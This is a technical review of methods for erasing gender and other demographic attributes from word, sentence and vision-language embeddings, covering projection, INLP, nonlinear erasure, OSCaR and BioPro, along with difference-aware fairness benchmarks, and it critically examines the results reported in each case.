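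Much of the attribute can survive if the deleted direction is close to the difference between the two groups' means but doesn't match it exactly. If the cosine between them is 0.95, 31 percent of the difference's length remains (√(1 − 0.95²)). Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and their means are six standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier then labels 99.9 percent of inputs correctly before the projection and 83 percent afterwards.

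Even if perfect pairs gave the pure gender direction, projecting it out could leave gender predictable when the groups also differ in other ways. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are doctors, and the rest are nurses. After the projection, a probe could still predict "man" for every doctor and "woman" for every nurse. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be right 80 percent of the time.

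To get linear guardedness, one can instead project out the difference between class means in a large labelled sample, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* calls Mean Projection. This requires removing at most k − 1 directions for an attribute with k values. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees cover only the data used to fit the projection. A probe trained and tested on the same data will perform at chance by construction, so only a test on new data is informative.

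### The neighbours of "nurse"

Early work on debiasing word embeddings judged success mainly by the gender direction itself. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the debiased embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues beyond that direction. They removed names, odd strings and words that are gendered by definition from the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, which left 26,189. They measured each word's original bias by its dot product with he − she, and took the 500 most male-biased words, such as "burly", and the 500 most female-biased, such as "petite". They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm that receives no labels, to split the 1,000 words into two clusters.

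The clusters matched gender for 99.9 percent of the words before debiasing and for 92.5 percent afterwards. A flat boundary always separates two k-means clusters, so this result alone shows that a linear classifier could still recover most of the gender labels.

Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Projection lowered its accuracy only from 98.25 to 88.88 percent. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, which tries to concentrate gender in a single coordinate during training so that users can drop that coordinate. Accuracy was 85.6 percent for clustering and 96.53 percent for classification.

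Simple arithmetic explains why so much survives. Projecting out a direction u changes the dot product of two words from a·b to

a·b − (a·u)(b·u)

If two words have length 1 and a gender component of 0.2, projecting out that component changes their dot product by only 0.04. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after projection.

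Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias. They worry that a classifier screening CVs could learn from biased hiring data to mark down one stereotypically female word, and then mark down similar words too, even if it never uses the word "she".

### Fit, project, repeat

Gonen and Goldberg then helped to develop a more thorough method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns its directions from labelled embeddings instead of taking them from pairs:

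1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Scale its weight vector w to length 1, and multiply every embedding by I − wwᵀ.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. Each round removes one direction if the attribute has two values, and can remove several if it has more. Every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds are together equivalent to a single orthogonal projection.

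Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe embeddings, labelling words as male-biased or female-biased by their original position along he − she. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100 percent accuracy before INLP and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, whereas projecting out the differences of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs left it at 80.7 percent, because the pairs missed much of the mean difference between the two groups.

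The neighbour test improved less. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. But Ravfogel and colleagues note that the neighbours of "chemist" may be male-biased simply because they are other scientific words. Some of what Gonen and Goldberg measured may therefore be ordinary meaning, which a debiasing method should keep.

By the theorem about equal averages, projecting out the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀ is enough to make every direction useless to a linear predictor of gender. Before the projection, nearly every direction carries a little information about gender, because the group averages differ along any direction v for which v·(μ₁ − μ₀) isn't zero. Ravfogel and colleagues say that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace, but the theorem suggests that many directions can carry this information without each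 having to be removed separately.

INLP takes many rounds because the classifier's direction usually differs from the mean difference. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (1, 1), and the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first within each group. The best linear classifier gives the noisier coordinate less weight and uses the direction (1, 0.25). Projecting out this direction leaves 51 percent of the length of the mean difference for later rounds to remove.

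*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* repeated the experiments and found that a single Mean Projection removed gender information as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' neighbourhoods less. On SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, INLP raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it unchanged. But deleting random directions after Mean Projection produced the same gain, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

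Extra rounds can delete much of the embedding. *LEACE* describes an attempt to remove part of speech, which had 18 values, from 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common value. The LEACE method, which uses an oblique rather than orthogonal projection, needed to delete only 17.

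### Overwriting coordinates or projecting them

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* applies INLP to vision-language models. It responds to Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID; Jung et al., 2024), which trains a random forest to predict the attribute and picks the coordinates the forest relies on most, typically 100 of CLIP's 512. SFID then averages the embeddings of the inputs the forest is least certain about, and overwrites the chosen coordinates of every embedding with the corresponding values from that average.

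The paper tests three assumptions behind this design on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. The top 100 coordinates for different attributes overlapped, which would not happen if each attribute had its own coordinates. Gender shared 37 with race and 31 with age, while age and race shared 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20, so the evidence for entanglement is much stronger for gender than for age and race. The important coordinates also changed between datasets. Only 40 of the top 100 for gender on FairFace were also in the top 100 on FACET, a collection of photographs of people at work.

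The third assumption is that most of the attribute lies in the chosen coordinates. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could predict each attribute after each attempt to remove it. SPD (Subspace Projection Debiasing) is the paper's own method, and r is the number of removal steps.

| Attribute | Original | SFID | SPD, r = 1 | SPD, r = 5 | SPD, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.677 | 0.593 |
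| Race | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.275 | 0.191 |
| Age | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 0.300 | 0.296 |

SFID overwrote a fifth of the embedding and left the probes almost as accurate as before. SPD reduced their accuracy much more after five steps, but the gender probe was still well above chance after ten. The paper takes chance to be 0.5 for gender, 0.143 for race and 0.111 for age. These figures assume that all categories are equally common, so the age probe may beat a constant guess by less than it appears to.

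The paper describes r as the number of removed directions, but it isn't entirely clear how many directions one step removes. For gender it is almost certainly one, since a two-way linear classifier has only one direction. For race and age, the paper's equations allow each step to remove up to one direction per category, which would be seven for race and nine for age. The results fit these larger numbers. Ten steps against age reduced the gender probe's accuracy to 0.555, lower than ten steps against gender did, which would be surprising if both had removed ten directions.

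The slides for *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* claim that probe accuracy approaches chance and that removing one attribute leaves the others intact. Both claims come close to holding at the same setting only for gender. Ten steps against race also reduced gender accuracy from 0.947 to 0.683.

The paper takes the small effect of one step as evidence that gender is spread over several directions. As with word embeddings, the small effect is partly due to how INLP chooses directions. Projecting out the difference between the average male and female embeddings would reduce a linear probe to chance accuracy on the fitting data in one step, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

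After projecting, SPD adds something back:

x″ = (I − UUᵀ)x + UUᵀx̄

Here x̄ is the average embedding of the inputs about which a random forest is least certain. This step adds the same vector to every embedding, so it can't help a linear probe tell the groups apart. It is meant to keep edited embeddings close to the region where real ones lie. When the model sorted photographs by occupation, the step raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points and had almost no effect on fairness.

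The next table compares SFID with five steps of SPD on two tasks. The occupation gap measures how differently a model treats demographic groups when it assigns photographs to 52 occupations. With that many occupations, the paper's formula could not give a value above 3.8 percent, so the figures probably compare accuracy within each occupation. Search skew measures how far the gender mix of the top 100 results for a neutral caption differs from the collection's. Lower values are better on both measures.

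| Model | Gap, original | Gap, SFID | Gap, SPD | Skew, original | Skew, SFID | Skew, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 11.08 | 9.63 | 9.55 | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 11.60 | 10.15 | 9.94 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| X-VLM | 11.72 | 9.91 | 9.85 | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.186 |

SPD reduced both measures for every model but lowered accuracy on occupations by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Its lead over SFID was small compared with the standard deviations, which were about 0.8 for the gap and 0.06 to 0.12 for the skew, even though SFID had barely affected the gender probe. This is likely because a probe can use gender information anywhere in the embedding, while the occupation task uses only the directions of 52 sentence embeddings. Gender information along other directions doesn't affect the task's result.

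In search with the ResNet-50 model, going from one step to five reduced the skew from 0.161 to 0.118. Going to ten brought almost no further reduction, and the share of searches that ranked the right image first fell from 57.0 to 55.3 percent.

Image generators remained heavily skewed by gender after SPD. The paper's test used ten generated pictures for each of 83 occupations and measured the share that showed the more common gender. SPD reduced this share from 83.3 to 78.7 percent in Stable Diffusion XL, and from 84.9 to 81.2 percent in another generator, CoDi. A generator that chose gender by flipping a fair coin would score about 62 percent rather than 50, because ten flips rarely split evenly.

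### Information that averages hide

Making the groups' averages equal stops only linear predictors from recovering the attribute. Suppose one group is split evenly between −1 and +1 on a line, and everyone in the other group is at 0. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant. But squaring the positions separates the groups perfectly, since it gives 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second.

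Ordinary steps in an AI system can have a similar effect. Many systems, for example, scale every embedding to length 1. Suppose one group has the embeddings (0, 1) and (0, 3), and another has (2, 2) and (−2, 2). Both groups average (0, 2), and a linear probe can't separate them. Scaling turns the first group into (0, 1) twice and the second into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so a linear probe can now separate the groups by their second coordinate.

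Two groups with the same average score can also rank differently. If half the men in a picture library score +1 against a query, the other half score −1, and all the women score 0, both groups average 0, but the top results are all men.

Trained classifiers find such patterns in real embeddings. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the GloVe words to 49.3 percent, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. After Mean Projection, a nonlinear classifier reached 81.6 percent. But a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance on the INLP embeddings. The failure of one nonlinear classifier is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

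The same projection can also be applied to nonlinear features of an embedding. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) computes many cosines of random combinations of the embedding's coordinates, averages these new features for each group, and projects out the differences between the averages. A simpler version adds x² as a second feature in the example with groups at ±1 and 0. The group averages become (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the projection deletes x², the feature that separates the groups. But x remains, and a later network can square it again.

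*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) raises this objection to earlier methods of the same type. Mogharabin and colleagues prove a broader guarantee for KINDER, but it depends on a particular model of how the groups' features differ.

### The cost of nonlinear removal

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, is designed to make the embedding statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier of any kind can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the embedding and functions of the attribute. With a rich enough family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

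In each round of Obliviator, a neural network re-encodes the embeddings to lower their HSIC with the attribute while keeping their HSIC with the original embeddings high. If labels for the later task are available, the network is also trained to preserve the encoding's dependence on them. A second step then rearranges the encoding to make useful information easier to keep in the next round.

The tests used short biographies labeled by gender and profession, and tweets labeled by race and either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. Akbari and colleagues tried to predict the attribute from each method's output with several nonlinear classifiers, and reported the accuracy of the most successful one. On ordinary BERT embeddings, accuracy after the best earlier method was still 8 to 12 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. On BERT models fine-tuned for the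 task, it was 12 to 14 points above chance. After Obliviator, accuracy was at chance in every case.

Removing race from the tweets reduced accuracy only slightly when Obliviator had the task labels, and more when it didn't. On the biographies, erasing gender damaged LLaMA's embeddings less than BERT's or GPT-2's. When Obliviator had profession labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's embeddings reduced profession accuracy only a little. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession depends on how a particular model has mixed the two, and isn't necessarily fixed by how they are related in the world.

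A later method reduced the price further. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e that turns each embedding x into a new vector z, and a decoder d that must rebuild x from z and the attribute label c. They minimize

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so z doesn't need to contain gender for the reconstruction to succeed, and the HSIC term penalizes it if it does. But z must still contain everything else. The method needs no profession labels.

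The table gives profession accuracy on the biographies when a classifier predicts gender about equally well after either method. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
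| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues put chance accuracy for gender at about 56 percent, so removal was incomplete in the LLaMA comparison. *LEACE* reports that its linear method reduced profession accuracy on BERT embeddings of the same kind of biographies from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing nonlinear information lowers profession accuracy by several more points, even with the better of the two methods.

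If the autoencoder's reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, then z provably keeps as much information as any gender-free encoding can. A real network will meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also assumes that the rest of an embedding's content is independent of gender, which is false for biographies because some professions employ many more women than others. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small violations of this assumption caused correspondingly small losses.

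Unlike projection, both methods produce a new encoding instead of an edited version of the old embedding, so any classifier that used the old embeddings needs retraining. For the same reason, CLIP images re-encoded this way couldn't be compared with ordinary text queries. The autoencoder's decoder can convert z back into the original space, but only if someone supplies a value for gender.

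## How can a projection spare inputs where gender is stated or visible?

An edit that removes gender more thoroughly does more harm to inputs where gender is stated or visible. As the two doctor queries showed, one projection can remove both a stereotype and an instruction, and a captioning system may describe a clearly visible woman as "a person". To avoid this, one must either choose which inputs to edit or find an edit that affects these inputs differently from the rest. Both approaches require deciding when a system should distinguish between groups.

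### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has conflated two meanings of "discriminate", telling groups apart and treating them unjustly. The military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a language model that gives the same answer for men and women gets the law wrong. Assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist, because the first assumption matches a stereotype, so a moderation system that rates the two as equally harmful is mistaken.

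Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such distinctions "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. Only three both required a model to tell groups apart and specified whether the right answer depended on facts or on values.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. For half of the questions, the correct answer is one of two groups, and for the other half, the correct answer is that the groups are alike. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning they test facts. One question, for example, asks what a clothing store that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

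The other four benchmarks are normative, and each rests on a stated value. One includes a question about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that well-paid job. The answer for travel clerks is neither, as neither group is especially underrepresented there.

Let A be the number of correct answers among the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and let W be the number of the other 1,000 questions for which the model wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

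DiffAware = A / 1,000 and CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

Random guessing scores about 1/3 on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always treats the groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a right answer among them, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias and stereotypes lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. A projection makes a similar mistake if it maps "a female doctor" and "a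 doctor" to the same point.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, had DiffAware scores between 17 and 77 percent. Asking it to answer again, usually with an instruction to remove bias, reduced the scores to between 1 and 25 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore had each model decide whether group membership matters to the question before answering it. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score on all four benchmarks, to between 42 and 90 percent.

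However, the first decision was often wrong. On the affirmative action benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97 percent of questions, when it matters in half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60 to 52 percent. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first decision, accuracy rose to 86 percent. Supplying it also helped a lot on the cultural appropriation benchmark, but made little difference on the other two. So for at least some questions, deciding when to distinguish between groups is harder for a model than distinguishing between them correctly. Selective projection has the same difficulty, because it requires deciding which inputs to project.

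### The case for treating everyone alike

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several good reasons to prefer uniform treatment. It is easy to test by swapping the group and checking whether the output changes. Mistaken exceptions to it are also serious, because treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. US federal law allows differential treatment only in particular cases, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions restricted it further.

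Encouraging models to differentiate between groups can easily make them do it too much. When Wang and colleagues wrote prompts telling models that fair treatment need not be identical treatment, DiffAware rose on the normative benchmarks, but CtxtAware generally fell because the models had started to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

People also disagree about which answers are right. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer that neither group of management analysts needs extra effort, and would get a DiffAware score of 0 on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and values instead of averaging all eight.

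*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness as the absence of disparate treatment wherever identity isn't relevant to the interaction. In principle, this is compatible with difference awareness, because both allow for cases where identity is relevant. They differ mainly in what to assume when relevance is unclear.

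Tang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust small differences in the scores. They asked 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, changing only how the answer choices looked and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. For the median combination of model and benchmark, format explained 90 percent of the variance in DiffAware and 85 percent in CtxtAware. The rest came from repeated runs of the same format, so these figures compare the effect of format with random variation, not with differences between models. But changing the format also reordered the models, moving some from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

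Uniform treatment is also reasonable for image captions, and may be best for some uses, because a captioner that always wrote "person" would never state anyone's gender wrongly. Selective debiasing is for applications where losing gender information matters, such as captions for blind users, who would otherwise miss something that sighted people can see in the photograph.

### Lists of exempt words

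The first way to spare legitimate uses of gender was to list the words that should keep it. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied their projection only to words outside a list of gender-specific terms, and Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative method (INLP) also exempts a list of words when applied to word embeddings. A list suits a model that gives each word one fixed embedding, because someone can, in principle, go through the vocabulary and decide whether to exempt each word.

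In practice, the list is never complete. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *OSCaR* that nobody can predict every word with a meaningful gender component. "Pregnant", for instance, should be closer to "mother" than to "father". Thousands of first names also carry gender information, and most are missing from such lists. Names don't come in natural pairs like "uncle" and "aunt", so Bolukbasi and colleagues' equalising step doesn't work for them.

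Without exemptions, a projection also removes gender information that a model needs. Dev and colleagues gave a model the sentence "A matriarch sold a watch" and asked whether it implies that a woman sold a watch. With the original GloVe embeddings, the model gave "yes" a probability of 97 percent. After the projection, this fell to 16 percent, and the most probable answer was that the sentence neither implies nor contradicts the claim.

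### Making gender and occupation perpendicular

OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) avoids exemption lists by changing how two concepts relate without deleting either. It uses one direction for gender and another for a concept that should be independent of gender, such as occupation. If the two directions aren't at right angles, moving along one also moves a word partly along the other. OSCaR rotates one of them until they are perpendicular.

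Suppose the gender and occupation directions are 60 degrees apart. OSCaR changes only the part of each embedding that lies in the plane containing both directions. It keeps the gender direction fixed and turns the occupation direction by 30 degrees, which makes the two orthogonal. Words between them turn proportionately less, so a word whose part in the plane lies 30 degrees from the gender direction moves to 45 degrees. The rotation also shrinks beyond the occupation direction, reaching zero at the opposite end of the gender axis.

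This graded rotation keeps "he" and "she" different and makes occupation as a whole neutral, but it doesn't make every occupation neutral. In the same example, a word at 120 degrees moves to 135 degrees and becomes more gendered, because its gender component grows from 0.5 to 0.71 of its length in the plane. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising debiasing methods, also notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts perpendicular as a whole without removing every association between them.

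Dev and colleagues reversed the roles when they tested OSCaR, keeping the occupation direction fixed and rotating the difference between "he" and "she". They devised two tests to measure how much legitimate gender information each debiasing method kept, as well as how much bias it removed.

The first, WEAT*, adapts an existing bias test. It measures how much closer words such as "man", "boy" and "son" are to male terms than "woman", "girl" and "daughter" are. A high score is good because these words should differ by gender, whereas in the original test, which uses words such as occupations, it indicates bias. One version used 700 typically male and 700 typically female names as the terms for comparison.

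The second, the Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT), tests whether a model built on the embeddings recognises implication and contradiction, with about 47,000 sentence pairs for each. For example, "The lady bought a bagel" implies that a woman bought a bagel and contradicts the statement that a man bought it. To measure bias, Dev and colleagues used about 1.9 million pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is "neutral".

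The table gives the results for GloVe. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | WEAT*, names | Correct implications | Correct contradictions | Correct "neutral" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 1.87 | 96.7% | 88.8% | 29.6% |
| One projection, all words | 1.39 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 39.7% |
| Projection with exempt and equalised words | 0.82 | 89.1% | 75.2% | 32.7% |
| INLP, with exempt words | 0.87 | 79.3% | 63.4% | 53.9% |
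| OSCaR | 1.54 | 91.1% | 75.9% | 41.4% |

OSCaR removed slightly more bias than the single projection and kept more legitimate gender information. INLP removed much more bias but lost the most legitimate gender information in the sentence tests. The method that exempts and equalises listed words scored 1.67 on the version of WEAT* that used "he" and "she" themselves, the highest of the four, but scored lowest on the version that used names, which shows the weakness of relying on lists. This method and INLP also had an advantage in some tests because their word lists overlapped with the test words.

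Dev and colleagues also tried the methods on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose embeddings depend on context. OSCaR raised the share of correct "neutral" answers from 32 to 59 percent, while a single projection raised it to 42 percent. All the methods kept at least 96 percent accuracy on the retention test, but this is weak evidence that the edits themselves were harmless. The edits changed only the first layer, and the fine-tuning that followed could have restored what they removed.

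OSCaR could, in principle, handle both doctor queries correctly, since it removes the link between doctors and men without deleting gender. But someone has to name in advance each concept it should separate from gender. In photographs, a captioner might guess a person's gender from a skateboard, a kitchen, a hat or a haircut, and each would need its own direction. It would be simpler to leave these associations in place and decide for each image whether to remove gender.

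### Using the projection to decide what to project

BioPro's captioning method makes this decision from the same embeddings that it edits. Lin and colleagues reason that a photograph of a clearly visible man or woman should extend further along the gender direction than one in which the person's gender is unclear. If so, a short projection indicates a neutral image and a long one an explicit image. The method has six steps:

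1. Take the 5,000 pairs of synthetic images described earlier, and feed each image to the captioning model with the usual prompt. Record the model's internal embedding of image and prompt together.
2. Apply the SVD to the difference vectors, as before, and keep the first two directions.
3. Take a set of real photographs with labels for whether gender is clear. For each, compute the absolute value of the dot product between its embedding and the first direction.
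4. Fit one curve to these values for the neutral photographs and another for the explicit ones. Both are skew-normal distributions, which resemble the usual bell curve but can have one tail longer than the other.
5. Use the two curves to choose a threshold δ.
6. When captioning a new photograph, project out both directions if its value is below δ. Otherwise, leave its embedding unchanged.

The model then writes the caption from the edited or unedited embedding. Only the first direction affects the selection, although the projection removes two.

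Write p_n for the neutral curve and p_e for the explicit one. Lin and colleagues choose the δ that maximises

∫₀^δ p_n(x) dx + λ ∫_δ^∞ p_e(x) dx

The first term is the share of neutral images below the threshold, which the method edits. The second is a weight λ times the share of explicit images above the threshold, which the method spares. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so p_n(δ) = λp_e(δ). Since neutral images cluster at low values, a larger λ should lower the threshold and protect more explicit images.

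The reported thresholds instead rise with λ. For the captioning model LLaVA-1.5, they are 6.95 at λ = 2, 8.70 at λ = 3 and 9.72 at λ = 4. The captions also change as expected if the method edits more images at larger λ. The experiments therefore probably applied the weight to the neutral term, rather than to the explicit term as printed. If so, the main setting, λ = 3, favours editing over sparing, because it puts the threshold where the explicit curve is three times as high as the neutral one.

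### What happened to the captions

Lin and colleagues tested BioPro on photographs from MS-COCO, a standard captioning dataset. Annotators had been unsure of the person's gender in 3,410 of them, for example because the person was partly hidden or facing away, and had marked it as clear in another 10,780. The researchers fitted the threshold on half of the photographs and tested the method on the other half.

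The main measure is the share of captions that contain a gendered word such as "man" or "woman". Ideally, it is zero for neutral images and unchanged for explicit ones. A composite score combines the two:

composite = √(N² + (E − E₀)²)

N is the percentage for neutral images, E is the percentage for explicit images, and E₀ is the original model's percentage for explicit images. Lower percentages are better. The results below come from the version of the paper presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are open models with about 7 billion weights each, much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

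| Method | LLaVA-1.5, neutral | LLaVA-1.5, explicit | LLaVA-1.5, composite | LLaVA-NeXT, neutral | LLaVA-NeXT, explicit | LLaVA-NeXT, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| First prompt | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Second prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| SFID | 35.5 | 79.7 | 35.5 | 16.3 | 73.4 | 16.4 |
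| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |
| BioPro, all images projected | 20.3 | 61.9 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 55.5 | 20.5 |

BioPro has the best composite score for both models. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced gendered captions by 13.2 percentage points for neutral images, but also by 11.5 points for explicit images. The result was weaker on LLaVA-NeXT, where gendered captions fell by 3.6 points for neutral images and 8.5 points for explicit ones, and the composite score improved only from 15.9 to 14.9.

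The composite score gives a percentage point the same weight in both groups, although there are about three times as many explicit images as neutral ones. If the test half had the same mix as the full collection, it contained about 1,705 neutral and 5,390 explicit images. In that case, BioPro removed gendered words from the captions of about 225 neutral images on LLaVA-1.5, but also from those of about 620 explicit images. For LLaVA-NeXT, the corresponding figures are about 60 and 460.

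These errors may not be equally serious. Calling a woman "a person" when her gender is visible is true but less informative, while calling someone seen from behind "a man" may be false. A user who cares mostly about avoiding false guesses could accept more vague descriptions in exchange for fewer false ones, but that user might do just as well by projecting every image.

The measure also counts any gendered word, even if it is wrong. If an edit changed "woman" to "man" in a caption, the explicit score would stay the same. Lin and colleagues define faithfulness as preserving the word that matches the image, so this measure only partly tests it.

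Both prompts told the model to use neutral language or avoid guessing when gender was unclear. They removed more gendered words from neutral captions than BioPro did, and far more from explicit ones. On LLaVA-1.5, the first prompt had almost the same effect as projecting every image. The models seem to have applied the instruction even when gender was clear, which resembles what Wang and colleagues found with instructions to avoid bias. The comparison is worth repeating on current models, because a more capable captioner might follow the condition better and a prompt is much easier to use than a projection.

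SFID, which overwrites selected coordinates, had almost no effect. LIBRA, a separate model that rewrites finished captions, added gendered words. LIBRA accepts only short texts, so Lin and colleagues had to give it LLaVA's long captions one sentence at a time, which may have made it perform worse.

BioPro otherwise did little harm to the captions. METEOR, a measure of how closely captions match human-written ones, fell from 0.317 to 0.315 on LLaVA-1.5. A CLIP-based measure of how well captions match their images fell from 0.316 to 0.315.

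The results depend moderately on the settings. Lin and colleagues tried one, two and four directions, each with λ at 2, 3 and 4. Across these nine settings on LLaVA-1.5, the neutral score ranged from 21.5 to 28.4 percent and the explicit score from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. The settings that did best on neutral images did worst on explicit ones, and vice versa. Each point gained on neutral images came with a loss of roughly one point on explicit images.

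With λ = 3, going from one direction to two lowered the neutral score from 26.8 to 23.0 percent, but going to four raised it slightly, to 24.0. The same images were edited in each case, because the selection uses only the first direction, so the third and fourth directions seem to contain little gender information that affects captions. The best composite score was 25.1, with two directions and λ = 4. (An earlier version of the paper printed a composite of 0.31 or 0.32 for all nine settings, evidently by mistake.)

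### Does the threshold pick the right images?

BioPro's threshold is most likely to miss the neutral images with the strongest bias, because it treats a long projection onto the gender direction as a sign of visible gender, and a stereotyped cue can also produce a long projection. For example, a photograph might show someone on a skateboard facing away from the camera. If the model has learned a strong enough association between skateboards and men, the embedding will pass the threshold, BioPro will leave it unchanged, and the model will probably write "a man".

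On LLaVA-1.5, 20.3 percent of neutral captions were gendered when every image was projected, compared with 23.0 percent when only images selected by the threshold were. Using the threshold therefore lost 2.7 points of the 15.9-point reduction that projection could achieve, or about a sixth. On LLaVA-NeXT, it lost about a fifth.

Explicit images with short projections are a larger problem. Projecting every image lowered the explicit score on LLaVA-1.5 by 18.4 points. With the threshold, the score still fell by 11.5 points, so the threshold prevented only a little over a third of the loss. Many of the affected photographs probably show people whose gender is clear to an annotator but contributes little to the embedding, perhaps because the people are small in the frame.

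Taking the absolute value could also treat men and women unequally. It measures distance from zero, but the natural neutral point is midway between the male and female embeddings, which may not be zero. Suppose explicit male images average 12 along the direction and explicit female images average −4, so the neutral point is 4. With a threshold of 8.7, the method would spare most of the men and edit most of the women. Lin and colleagues report one explicit score for men and women together, so their results can't rule this out. Computing the score separately for each would show whether it happens, and measuring distance from the midpoint could correct it.

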